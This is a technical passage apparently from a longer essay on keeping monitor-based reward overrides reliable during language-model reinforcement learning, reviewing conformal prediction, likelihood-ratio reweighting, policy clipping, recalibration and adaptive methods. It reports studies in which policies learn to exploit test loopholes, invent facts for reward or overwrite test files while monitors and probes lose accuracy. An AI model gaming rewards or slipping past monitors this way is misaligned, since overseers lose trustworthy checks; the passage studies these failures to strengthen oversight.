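The reward-tilting formula suggests why random errors do less harm. In the downward example, whether the process catches a departure depends on the program, so training can favour the programs it misses. Suppose instead that it missed each departure at random with 20% probability. Every departure would then have an average reward of 0.2, and in the idealised optimum its probability would be multiplied by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, before division by Z. The miss rate would stay at 20%. In a similar calculation for their task, Wong and colleagues report that, against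 a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, exploiting the loophole averaged 0.8 points and trying to solve the problem averaged about 1.25.

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to accuracy during it. Four judge models performed similarly on the validation data, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once training began. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges that were not. A second judge may therefore be a poor check on the first. In another task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by inventing facts. The probe caught 68% of such cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy changed.

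The researchers also measured drift in the probe's scores by running it on the same responses with activations from the starting model and then from the trained model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.24. With that much drift, a program that scored 0.95 at calibration would score 0.71 and no longer be flagged at a threshold of 0.9. When the researchers dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, the drift disappeared, although the model still exploited the loophole in some runs. This suggests that an override that withholds a doubtful rollout may disturb an activation-based score less than one that reverses its reward.

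Another probe was trained on outputs from three earlier runs of the same task, and its calibration did not carry over to new random seeds. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the same seeds, the score did not drift and the model never exploited the loophole. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the average score fell by 0.32, although the probe still suppressed exploitation.

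These experiments are limited as evidence about guarantees. They mostly concern missed exploits, so they don't establish whether the monitors wrongly flagged more than 5% of legitimate responses. The first probe's validation data also came from outside the programming task, so exchangeability was doubtful even before the first update. The loss of accuracy during training is therefore better evidence of the updates' effect than the final failure rate. The results also come from a single small model. In the biography task, a stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier examples, fully suppressed the invention of facts. But a lower threshold also flags more legitimate responses, and an override guarantee would have to limit those wrong flags.

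*Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect. Its system monitors a pretrained policy, such as one that controls a simulated walking robot or quadcopter, and warns of failures before they happen. If calibration and test episodes are exchangeable, the rate of failures without a warning stays below a chosen limit. When the researchers violated exchangeability, that rate rose relatively gradually. However, their policies had finished training and gained nothing from failures the system missed. In the programming task, the policy received the full reward for passing the tests whenever a monitor missed an exploit.

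## Reweighting old calibration data for a new policy

A policy update changes which programs the model writes, but not whether a given program is correct. The lower-middle median program is still wrong after the update, and a fixed test suite or a frozen judge still gives it the same evidence score. A developer can therefore keep the old labels and correct only for the change in how often the policy writes each labelled program.

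### What an update leaves fixed

Suppose designer intent, the specified objective and the evidence score depend only on the prompt x and the output a. At a fixed threshold, the loss ℓ(x, a), such as 1 for a wrong override and 0 otherwise, is then the same under every policy. If the distribution of prompts also stays the same:

expected loss under the new policy = average over old rollouts of [new(a | x) / old(a | x)] × ℓ(x, a)

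The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. As Prinster and colleagues point out, developers don't have to estimate this shift from data, because they know the exact probability each policy gives each output. For a language model, they run both versions over the stored text and multiply the token ratios. The probabilities must reflect the temperature and other sampling settings used for the rollouts.

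In the earlier sorting example, an update raised the share of sound median programs that sort by hand from 5% to 40%, which raised the false-override rate from about 1% to 4.3%. A developer could have calculated this without any new labels. Programs that sort by hand have a ratio of 0.40/0.05 = 8, and programs that call a library function have a ratio of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. Their old error rates were 10% and 0.5%, so the new rate is:

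0.05 × 8 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.63 × 0.5% = 4.3%

The calculation fails if anything else changes. A probe on the current policy's activations scores old programs differently, which changes the loss. Rescoring the stored programs with the new activations would fix this without new labels, as long as the calibration cases were not used in training. Switching to harder prompts changes the distribution of x. If the developer samples prompts from a known list, the ratio can include each prompt's change in probability, but the old labels provide no information about prompts added to the list.

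No weighting can make up for outputs that are missing from the calibration set. Suppose the new policy learns to overwrite the test file, which no calibration program does. The old cases then give no evidence about how often overrides of such programs are wrong. The theorems require that the old policy could have produced every output the new one can. Language models usually meet this requirement technically, because they give every token some probability, unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens. But an output with a probability of one in a billion under the old policy will almost never appear among 999 calibration cases.

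### Weighted ranks

Tibshirani and colleagues built this correction into conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, explain the idea by starting from the unordered set of n + 1 cases. Under exchangeability, each case has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the new one. If the calibration cases are independent draws from the old policy and the new case comes from the new policy, the probability is instead:

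P(case i is the new one) = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ₊₁)

Here wᵢ is the likelihood ratio of case i. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the new rollout had the highest score with probability 1/3. Suppose the new policy writes the first two programs half as often as before and the third four times as often. The probabilities that the new rollout has each of these scores become 0.5/5, 0.5/5 and 4/5. A process that overrides when the new score is above both calibration scores would then be wrong 80% of the time.

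Applied to overrides, which extends the published results, the method allows an override only if:

(weight of sound calibration cases scoring at least as high + w_new) / (weight of all sound calibration cases + w_new) ≤ α

A sound rollout from the new policy is then overridden with probability at most α. Multiplying every weight by the same constant makes no difference, so the developer doesn't need to know how common sound cases are under either policy.

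The new rollout's weight appears in the numerator, so the process abstains on outputs that have become much more common. With 999 sound calibration cases whose weights average 1 and a 1% limit, it cannot override any rollout with a weight above about 10, whatever its score. This helps when a policy learns to trigger wrong overrides, but it also prevents correct overrides of newly common programs.

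### When the old cases shaped the new policy

These weights assume that the new policy would have been the same with different calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption and calls the resulting problem feedback covariate shift. In its main example, an engineer measures some proteins, fits a model to the measurements, and uses the model to design new proteins, so different measurements would have led to different designs.

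The correct weight for case i is found by imagining that it swapped places with the new case. The numerator of the ratio is the probability of case i under the policy trained on the swapped data. In the earlier coin example, a first toss of heads brings in a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads then tails has probability 5% and tails then heads has probability 25%, so if the two tosses gave one of each, the second was heads with probability 25/30, or 83%. If the first toss was in fact heads, ordinary likelihood ratios would give 90% instead, because they would use the biased coin's probabilities for the second toss in either order.

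For some simple models, fitting n + 1 models is enough to calculate the swaps. With 999 calibration cases, a language-model developer would need 1,000 training runs. Fannjiang and colleagues note that the ordinary weights are closer to the correct ones when changing one case has little effect on the trained model.

They also describe a way to avoid the problem, which is to split the labelled data at random into one part that can influence training and another that is used only for calibration. Once the first part is fixed, the new policy is independent of the calibration cases, so ordinary likelihood ratios are valid again. For overrides, this means that labels used to set the threshold for one round of training can't be reused as the calibration set for the next. If 1,000 labels were split evenly across five rounds, each round would get 200.

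The 2024 paper by Prinster and colleagues extends the swap to any number of rounds. The weight of case i becomes the total probability of every ordering in which case i comes last, divided by the total probability of all orderings. Conformal prediction with these *permutation weights* is valid for any data distribution that has a density, so the theory no longer requires exchangeability. Exchangeability still simplifies the calculation, because it makes all orderings equally probable and removes the need to compute their probabilities.

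Without the shortcut, the amount of computation grows factorially with the number of cases, and ten cases have 3.6 million orderings. If the first 1,000 cases are independent draws from one policy and three more rounds add one case each, the exact calculation still involves about a billion terms. The researchers therefore approximate the weights using only the most recent rounds.

They tested this on simulated protein design, starting with 32 training and 32 calibration proteins and repeating the experiment 500 times. When the weights covered the last three or four rounds, the prediction intervals contained the true value at least as often as intended in all ten rounds. Unweighted intervals and intervals corrected for a single round did not. But the weighted intervals were sometimes infinitely wide. The equivalent for overrides would be a round in which the process must abstain on some rollouts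 regardless of the evidence.

### Limiting the policy instead of the threshold

Raising the threshold is one response to a risky update. Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control changes the policy instead. It starts from a safe policy, whose risk is already within the limit, and an optimized policy whose risk is unknown. It then combines them by clipping the likelihood ratio:

clipped(a | x) ∝ min[optimized(a | x), β × safe(a | x)]

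With a very small β, the clipped policy is the safe policy, and with a very large β, it is the optimized one. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty in the previous section.) Clipping also rules out any output that the safe policy cannot produce.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every program in the sorting example is sound. Clipping at β = 2.25 cuts the share of programs that sort by hand from 0.40 to 2.25 × 0.05 = 0.1125, while the share that use the library stays at 0.60. After the shares are rescaled to sum to 1, 15.8% of programs sort by hand. The old threshold then wrongly overrides 2.0% of programs, compared with 4.3% under the unclipped policy.

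The developer can sample from the clipped policy by generating rollouts from the optimized policy and keeping each one with probability min(1, β / ratio). This probability is 28% for programs that sort by hand and 100% for the others. Overall, the developer keeps 71% of rollouts.

The method finds β as follows:

1. Start with the smallest β and compute the clipped policy's likelihood ratio for each calibration case.
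2. Estimate the risk as the weighted average loss, adding a hypothetical new case with the largest plausible weight and the worst possible loss.
3. If the estimate is within the limit α, increase β and repeat.
4. At the first failure, return to the last β that passed.

Searching upward from the safe policy reduces a selection bias. A developer who instead estimated the risk of every candidate and chose the most aggressive one that passed would tend to pick a policy whose estimated risk was too low by chance. The generalized rule for non-monotone losses uses the same search direction.

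For losses between 0 and B, the guarantee is:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

The stability term ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. With a 2% limit on wrong overrides and an ε of 1%, the bound is 2% + 0.98%, or nearly 3%. When α is small, lowering it further makes the extra term slightly larger, so a strict limit requires a very stable β.

This theorem suits overrides better than the generalized rule because the threshold stays fixed and only the policy changes, so jumps in the loss no longer matter. Prinster and colleagues prove that clipping guarantees the policy changes smoothly enough, because a 1% change in β changes any output's probability by at most about 1%.

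The theorem assumes exact permutation weights, which require too much computation over many rounds. In practice, the method treats all earlier data as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies and estimates the largest weight from a sample. The proof doesn't cover either approximation.

### Experiments with conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning, in which a model chooses the data it will learn from next. They used datasets on robot-arm movement, aircraft noise and medical spending. The model started with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The researchers marked some records as forbidden, mostly unusual ones, which such a model also tends to choose. The method kept the rate of choosing forbidden records within a 20% limit while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended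 up lower than without the limit.

A second experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 tokens, as a stand-in for biological molecules. Some pairs of neighbouring tokens made a sequence invalid. During 20 rounds of training toward better sequences, the unrestricted model soon produced more than 80% invalid ones. Conformal policy control held the invalid share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a third test, on a two-dimensional optimization problem, conformal policy control kept violations below a 40% limit at all three exploration settings, while the standard method exceeded the limit.

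These results show that the method can restrain a policy that is moving toward violations. However, the limits ranged from 20% to more than 60%, far looser than a 1% limit on wrong overrides, and the sequences were much shorter than most programs.

### What a limit on the policy would do for overrides

To use this method in training, a developer could calibrate the override threshold to a 1% joint error rate under the starting policy, then let the policy change until the estimated rate reaches 2%. Calibrating to 2% from the start would leave no room for the policy to change.

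The limit would also slow useful learning. In the earlier example of upward overrides, one round of training raised wrong overrides from 1% to 2.4% of rollouts and sound passes from 30% to 72.3%. Both types earned the same reward, so both grew by the same factor. Clipping also limits both by the same factor, so holding wrong overrides to 2% holds sound passes to 60%. To limit wrong overrides without limiting sound passes, the developer would need an evidence score that separates the two types, and that score would prevent the wrong overrides directly.

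A cap on the likelihood ratio also gives a bound that needs no new labels. If no output becomes more than c times as probable, no type of error can become more than c times as common. A cap of 2 keeps a 1% joint error rate to at most 2%, and it limits missed departures in the same way. Unlike the total-variation bound, this one scales with the original error rate. It doesn't bound selective risk, because the cap doesn't limit how rare correct overrides can become. If the policy stopped writing the programs that the process correctly overrides, nearly all the remaining overrides could be wrong.

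Common training methods such as GRPO already clip likelihood ratios, but they usually do so one token at a time and only inside the update formula. Even if no token's ratio exceeded 1.2, the ratio for a 500-token program could reach 1.2⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁹. A developer would have to measure the ratio for each whole rollout and discard some rollouts after generating them. The update would also have to account for the remaining rollouts no longer being a fair sample from the current model.

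### From average to high-probability control

Conformal policy control limits the risk on average. Guo and colleagues want each round's policy to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and propose a different approximation to the permutation weights.

Computing the exact weights would require retraining the policy for every possible ordering of the data. Guo and colleagues keep the trained policies fixed and reorder only the cases. This makes the calculation feasible but drops part of the feedback correction, because a different ordering would have produced different policies. If all the old data came from one policy, the exact weights under this simplification are normalized likelihood ratios.

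Even with fixed policies there are too many orderings to sum over, so the *Sinkhorn algorithm* is used to approximate the weights. It starts with a table with a row for each round's policy and a column for each case, where each entry is the probability that the policy gives to that case's output. The algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row and every column adds up to 1. The approximate weights are the entries in the last row.

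In tests, Guo and colleagues found that the approximation error was small, but it can be large when there is very little data. In the two-coin example, with the second coin fixed as the biased one, the algorithm gives a 75% probability that the second toss was heads. The exact answer for fixed coins is 90%, and the answer that allows for feedback is 83%.

The method chooses among candidate policies by adding a safety margin to each risk estimate. Ideally, with probability 1 − δ, the margin would be at least as large as the largest underestimate of risk among the candidates. Any candidate whose estimate plus margin is within the limit would then be acceptable, even if it was found by searching. If none passes, the developer uses a known safe policy.

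The size of the largest underestimate is unknown, so the method simulates it with a *Gaussian multiplier bootstrap*. It multiplies each case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate, and records the largest total. It repeats this many times and sets the margin to the value that a share δ of the recorded totals exceed.

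The guarantee is asymptotic because the simulated errors match the real ones only in the limit of many rounds. The difference can matter when errors are rare. For example, with one candidate, 100 equally weighted calibration cases and no wrong overrides, the bootstrap's 95% upper limit on the joint error rate is about 2.6%, while the exact binomial limit is 3.0%. A process with a true rate just above 2.6% would make no wrong overrides in 100 cases about 7% of the time, more than the 5% allowed.

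The proof also requires every possible action to have a probability above some fixed positive number. This is reasonable when a policy chooses among a few diagnoses, but for programs of hundreds of tokens any such number would be too small to be useful.

In the experiments, the high-probability method had lower risk than the alternatives on all three main tasks and met its targets. In a breast-cancer task, the policy had to keep missed cancers within a 4% limit with 90% probability. The researchers ran it 500 times, starting with 50 cases and adding 20 per round. A simpler version of the method that controls only the average stayed below the limit from the start, while a method with ordinary likelihood ratios needed much more data to do so.

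The closest test to an override process used SafetyBench, a set of safety questions that a language model could answer or decline. It set a 10% limit on selective risk, the error rate among answered questions. But the researchers used a fixed series of fine-tuned models, so the calibration data had no influence on later policies. In their other language-model test, on medical claims, the policy didn't change. They have therefore not yet tested the method on a language model with the feedback that overrides would create.

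### The cost of a large update

All these methods need old cases that resemble the new policy's output. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) calculated how many draws from an old distribution are needed to estimate an average under a new one by reweighting. When the logarithm of the likelihood ratio stays close to its average, the number is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. That is about 148 draws at 5 nats and 22,000 at 10.

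The divergence is an average log-ratio, so when it is 5 nats, a typical rollout from the new policy is about e⁵ = 148 times as probable under that policy as under the old one. A sample of old rollouts much smaller than 148 will probably contain nothing like it.

These figures are only the minimum for a rough estimate. Unequal weights reduce the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. The effective sample size is roughly n divided by the average squared weight, and that average is at least exp(KL). At a KL of 5 nats, 999 labelled cases therefore have an effective sample size of at most about seven.

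With weighted ranks, the shortage makes the process abstain, because a new rollout's own weight can exceed the error allowance. The table shows how many sound calibration cases the process needs before it can override a typical new rollout at a 1% limit, even if none of those cases scores as high as the rollout. The counts are for 500-token programs and assume calibration weights that average 1.

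| KL per program | KL per token | Typical likelihood ratio | Sound cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.001 | 1.6 | 163 |
| 2 nats | 0.004 | 7.4 | 732 |
| 5 nats | 0.01 | 148 | 14,700 |
| 10 nats | 0.02 | 22,026 | 2.2 million |

Clipping the policy similarly discards many rollouts. With β = 2 and a typical ratio of 148, it keeps only about one rollout in 74.

Successful training makes large divergences hard to avoid. If a policy used to solve a problem once in 148 attempts and now solves it every time, its divergence from the old policy on that prompt is at least ln(148), or about 5 nats, however carefully the developer limits other changes. On such a prompt, all eight rollouts in most groups of eight would originally have failed, so a single upward override could have determined the whole update. Old calibration data therefore become less useful fastest on the prompts where an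 override has the most influence.

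## Recalibrating as training proceeds

When old rollouts no longer resemble the policy's output, a developer can pause training at a checkpoint and generate new rollouts from the current policy. A reviewer labels those the process might override, and the developer uses the labels to reset the threshold. This restores exchangeability until the next policy update.

### Fresh labels at every checkpoint

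The policy and the evidence score must stay fixed during sampling and labelling. If the fresh rollouts come from different prompts, drawn in the same way as the training prompts, they are independent draws from the source of the next training batch. It doesn't matter how earlier overrides shaped the policy, and the developer needs no likelihood ratios. The score can use the policy's own activations, because the same policy produces them for both the calibration cases and the new ones. A binomial test then gives an upper bound on selective risk under this policy that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

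The next update ends the guarantee. If the process recalibrates every 50 updates, the bound strictly covers only the first of the 50 batches.

Repeated recalibration also increases the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set at least once. With a 5% failure probability at each of 20 independent recalibrations, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes could be as high as 64%. Splitting a total failure probability of 5% equally across the recalibrations leaves 0.25% for each, as in the Bonferroni correction. For a 5% limit on selective risk, each recalibration then needs 117 labelled overrides with no mistakes, or 2,340 over the whole run. At the earlier rate of 258 overrides per 10,000 rollouts, each recalibration takes about 4,500 rollouts. A 25% limit on selective risk needs only 420 labels over the whole run, and a 1% limit needs 11,940.

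These are minimum numbers, and even a good process would often fail the test. If 1% of overrides are wrong, a sample of 117 has a 31% chance of containing no mistakes. About 14 of the 20 recalibrations would then fail, and after each failure the process could make no overrides until the next recalibration. Allowing one mistake raises the requirement to 161 labels per recalibration, but the process would pass 52% of the time.

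A developer who doesn't know how many recalibrations a run will need can give the j-th one a failure probability of δ / [j(j + 1)]. These shares never add up to more than δ. The twentieth recalibration then requires 177 error-free overrides instead of 117.

### Conformal thresholds inside a training run

*C-GRPO*, from November 2026, recalibrates regularly during language-model training, but it decides when to stop sampling, not whether to override. Plain GRPO might generate 32 rollouts for every prompt, while C-GRPO starts with 2 and increases to 4, 8, 16 and 32 only while the answer remains uncertain. For mathematics and science questions, it lists the sampled answers from most to least frequent until their combined share reaches a calibrated threshold. Sampling stops if the list contains only one answer. Calibration aims to keep coverage, the probability that the list includes the correct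 answer, at or above 1 − δ. With a 7-billion-parameter model, C-GRPO used 49% to 70% fewer training rollouts than plain GRPO, at about the same accuracy.

The main runs lasted 300 steps and recalibrated every 50. Each time, the current policy wrote 32 new answers to each of the same 200 calibration prompts, for a total of 38,400 answers over six recalibrations. This took 6.6% of the running time when the researchers generated the answers in large batches, but 36% to 47% of training time in a shorter check with the released code. Nobody had to label the new answers, because each prompt came with a reference answer or a set of tests. Override calibration does need new labels, because a reviewer has to inspect each new program.

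Measured coverage on held-out problems was at most 0.2 points below and 0.9 points above its target on all six benchmarks, but these results are weak evidence. They are closer to the target than one would expect by chance, since differences of about three points would be normal with 200 calibration prompts and no more than 400 test prompts. The paper also describes 200 calibration prompts and at least 200 separate test prompts for every benchmark, although HumanEval has only 164 problems.

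The targets also changed during training. C-GRPO sets δ to the share of calibration prompts that the policy cannot solve in 32 attempts, plus five percentage points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the target coverage was only 44%. That may be reasonable for deciding how much to sample, where stopping on a wrong answer mostly wastes a chance to learn. But a limit on wrong overrides would give little protection if it loosened whenever the process performed badly.

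The paper notes that its runs depart from its theorem, which assumes a fixed policy and a fresh calibration set. The runs reuse the same prompts at every checkpoint and use the same answers to choose both δ and the thresholds. The paper recommends using separate prompts to choose δ. In an offline check, doing so changed the number of rollouts for fewer than 4% of prompts.

The runs also omit the correction for multiple tests. To cover five sample sizes and six checkpoints together, the theorem requires calibration at δ/30. A conformal threshold based on 200 prompts cannot support an error level below 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the overall δ would have to be at least about 15% for the method ever to stop early. Even with the correction, the guarantee limits the share of all prompts on which sampling stops at a wrong answer, not the share of stops that are wrong.

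An appendix on distribution shift applies the total-variation bound to coverage. When the researchers applied thresholds from grade-school mathematics to the graduate-level science questions, coverage fell from 87.9% to 70.4%, above the calculated minimum of 58.5%. They estimated the total-variation distance from a few features, such as solve rate and variation in response length, which probably understates the difference between such different sets of questions. The experiment also changed the questions rather than the policy.

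Another appendix bounds the expected error in a stale threshold by a multiple of the square root of the number of steps since calibration, so waiting four times as long doubles the bound. The bound contains unknown constants, so it can't be calculated for a particular run. Its proof also seems to have a gap, because it relies on a penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model rather than near the last checkpoint.

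In the experiments, recalibrating every 25 steps instead of 50 did not measurably improve accuracy, while waiting 100 steps raised the average number of rollouts per prompt from 10.4 to 13.5. These results concern efficiency. The paper reports coverage at the checkpoints but not immediately before them, when the thresholds are most out of date.

### Reusing calibration cases

C-GRPO's policy at step 100 depends on the 200 calibration prompts, because they set the thresholds for the first 100 steps. Freezing the policy before recalibrating doesn't remove this dependence, which can bias the next calibration.

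Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large the resulting error can be. They simulated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could exceed 50% on new data. A developer would make the same mistake by using one labelled set both to select signals for the evidence score and to set the threshold.

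The error can be much smaller when the results have less influence. In an example from *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026), two successive cuts should each keep at least half of the remaining cases, so at least 25% should remain after both. Using the same 40 calibration cases for both cuts leaves 24.4%, just below the target, while using fresh calibration cases for each cut leaves 27.3%.

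Dwork and colleagues' partial remedy is a *reusable holdout*, which restricts what an analyst can learn from the held-out data. Their Thresholdout algorithm estimates averages, such as the error rate of an override rule. If the training and held-out averages are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Noise in both the comparison and the returned average limits the influence of any single case. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them draw on the budget.

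The theorem's published constants make it impractical for a few recalibrations. Answering 20 questions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would require about 4.5 million held-out cases. Using a fresh sample for each question would require only about 27,000 cases in total, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. In Dwork and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm prevented overfitting with settings weaker than the proof requires.

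Their other method restricts the answers to pass or fail and counts the possible sequences of answers. If a developer tests 20 override rules in turn on one labelled pool, and the only information from the pool used to design each rule is the earlier verdicts, the developer could end up testing any of at most 2²⁰ − 1 (about a million) rules. Dividing the 5% failure probability among all of them raises the number of error-free overrides each rule needs for a 5% limit on selective risk from 117 to 329. The same labels can count for several rules, so the total number of labels could be far below 2,340 if the rules mostly override the same rollouts.

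This saving applies to new thresholds or evidence scores for rollouts from one policy. Neither method makes programs from an old policy representative of a new one. C-GRPO is less affected because its prompts stay representative as the policy supplies new answers. Rounding its thresholds to a few values would limit how much information about the prompts reaches training, and the counting argument could then cover the reuse.

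### When the threshold changes the data

Even with fresh labels, a new threshold affects which programs the policy learns to write. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study a similar problem in lending. A bank automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is below a cut-off, and applicants change their behaviour to get under it. The method starts with a threshold strict enough to make the loss zero and then loosens it in rounds. In each round it collects fresh cases under the current threshold, λ_old, and finds the loosest new threshold λ for which:

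average loss at λ + c + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α

The confidence width c allows for sampling error. The last term allows for any shift in the distribution of losses caused by the new threshold. It relies on the assumption that this shift is at most γ times the change in the threshold, and the developer must choose a τ at least as large as γ.

For example, suppose the limit on the joint error rate is 5%, the current threshold is 0.9, the confidence width is 1.5 percentage points and τ = 0.1. If a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly override 2% of the sampled rollouts, it passes, because the total is 2% + 1.5% + 1% = 4.5%. If a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly override 3%, it fails, because the total is 3% + 1.5% + 2% = 6.5%.

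Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold along the way stays within the risk limit and the final one is not much stricter than necessary. They tested the method on real credit data with simulated applicant reactions, using 2,000 cases per round and a 30% limit. The method controlled the risk when τ was at least γ, and also for some smaller values of τ.

Like standard conformal risk control, the method needs a monotone loss, a requirement that the joint error rate meets but selective risk does not. However, the joint error rate's loss jumps at the threshold, so the developer would have to smooth the decision there.

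The assumption about the reaction is that each threshold produces one distribution of cases, regardless of earlier thresholds. This fits training poorly. If a developer raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the policy still writes the programs it learned to write at 0.8. A policy also keeps changing under a fixed threshold. In the earlier example of upward overrides, wrong overrides rose from 1% of rollouts to 2.4% and then 2.8% while the threshold stayed the same, so the guard would have been zero throughout. The method also never raises the threshold, so it couldn't correct the increase.

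Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reaction depends on the history of deployments, but their guarantee doesn't cover that case. A developer could make the assumption more realistic by returning to the same starting model each round and training it for a fixed number of steps under the new threshold. Each round would then require a training run, and the guarantee would apply only to the policy at the end of that run. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also concerns an end point, the distribution that repeated retraining eventually reaches, but overrides influence the policy long before then.

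### Allowing for drift between policies

Recent methods from control theory tie the safety allowance to the change in the policy itself. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrate a radius around a pedestrian's predicted path that a self-driving car must avoid. They run the current policy 1,000 times, find the radius q that meets the coverage target, and add an offset for the next policy:

next radius = q + β × (largest change in the car's controls)

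Here β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the controls. The next policy and the radius depend on each other, so a numerical search finds a radius that is consistent with the policy it produces.

In the car simulation, which had a coverage target of 90%, recalibrating each time without the offset let coverage fall to almost zero in the early rounds, though it recovered once the radius stabilised. With the offset, coverage stayed at the target. In a drone simulation with 200 runs per round, coverage did not collapse without the offset, because the other drones already avoided collisions and reacted little to changes in the policy. Recalibrating without the offset can therefore fail badly if each update has a large effect.

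*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* extends the approach to controllers that use an imperfect model of a machine. In one example, the system is always safe under the policy that generated the calibration data. Adding a calibrated safety margin makes the next controller act more forcefully, which increases the model's errors, and under certain conditions the system then always leaves the safe region.

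These methods would need many runs at the low error rates that overrides require. To get a high-probability guarantee, they subtract the square-root term in Vovk's simpler formula from the allowed error rate before calibrating. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, an allowed error rate of 10% shrinks to 6.1%. At the same δ, the subtraction would leave nothing of a 1% rate with fewer than about 15,000 runs.

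Small changes can have large effects on a program, so an offset to the evidence score might also have to be so large that it would rule out every override.

Calibrating to a stricter error rate, to leave room for change between recalibrations, is more workable, though it goes beyond the published methods. Suppose the evidence score is fixed and, between recalibrations, the developer combines the earlier cap of c on likelihood ratios with a floor of 1/c. The floor keeps right overrides from becoming more than c times as rare, so the odds that an override is wrong grow by a factor of at most c². With c = 1.25, calibrating to a selective risk of 3.26% keeps the risk within 5% until the next recalibration. Each of 20 recalibrations would then need 181 error-free overrides instead of 117, or 3,620 in all. The floor would also slow the removal of bad programs.

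Each recalibration starts a new interval, so larger changes can build up over a run. A policy that goes from solving a prompt once in 148 attempts to solving it every time needs at least 23 intervals with c = 1.25 and at least eight with c = 2. With fewer intervals, the minimum number of labels falls from 4,278 to 3,112, but each test is harder to pass. If 0.5% of overrides are wrong, a recalibration has a 39% chance of passing at c = 1.25 and a 14% chance at c = 2.

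## Running guarantees that need no exchangeability

A developer can keep labelling overrides throughout the run, rather than waiting for the next checkpoint, and use each result to update the threshold. Some methods that do this have guarantees that don't depend on exchangeability, but these guarantees are weaker than those from a calibration set, or they need other assumptions.

### Adaptive conformal inference

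Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the error level after every round:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the level used to set the threshold in round t, err_t is 1 if round t has a mistake and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. For overrides, the process could set its threshold so that a share α_t of sound calibration cases score above it, and count each wrong override as a mistake. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, a wrong override lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, and a round without one raises it by 0.05 percentage points.

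The average error over T rounds then satisfies:

|average error − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

If the starting level α₁ is 0.05 and γ is 0.01, the right side is 96/T, which is 0.096 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0096 after 10,000. The bound involves no probability and holds for every sequence of cases, including one that an adversary chose.

Adding up the updates shows that the number of mistakes minus αT equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ, so the average number of mistakes per step can be far from α only if the level moves far from α₁. The level cannot fall below −γ, because below zero the process stops overriding and makes no mistakes. For the prediction sets that Gibbs and Candès study, a similar argument shows that the level stays below 1 + γ.

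Most of the 96 comes from that upper end, where the method makes too few mistakes. A developer who only wants to limit wrong overrides can use the lower end alone, which gives at most (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01 = 6 more mistakes than the target allows. However, training usually changes the policy after a batch of rollouts, so each round is a batch, and err_t is the share of its rollouts that the process wrongly overrides. The excess can then equal six whole batches of wrong overrides. In a run of 300 updates, that could raise a 5% average to 7%.

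### Why a long-run average suits training poorly

Suppose the process wrongly overrides 10% of rollouts in each of the first 100 batches and none in the next 100. The average is 5%, the intended rate, and adaptive conformal inference permits this sequence. But the first 100 updates trained the policy with twice that rate of wrong overrides. In the earlier example of upward overrides, a single round of training made such mistakes 2.4 times as common. Later batches without mistakes lower the average but don't remove what the policy learned from the earlier ones.

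Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, where this problem doesn't arise, because a bad forecast probably had no effect on the next day's price. A wrong override, by contrast, affects the next policy. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the method kept the two-year coverage rate near its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level did not.

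An average also gives little information about any one round. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a method can meet the long-run target exactly with prediction sets that each contain either every possible answer or none. Similarly, a process that overrides every rollout in one batch out of 20 and none in the others has a joint error rate of at most 5%.

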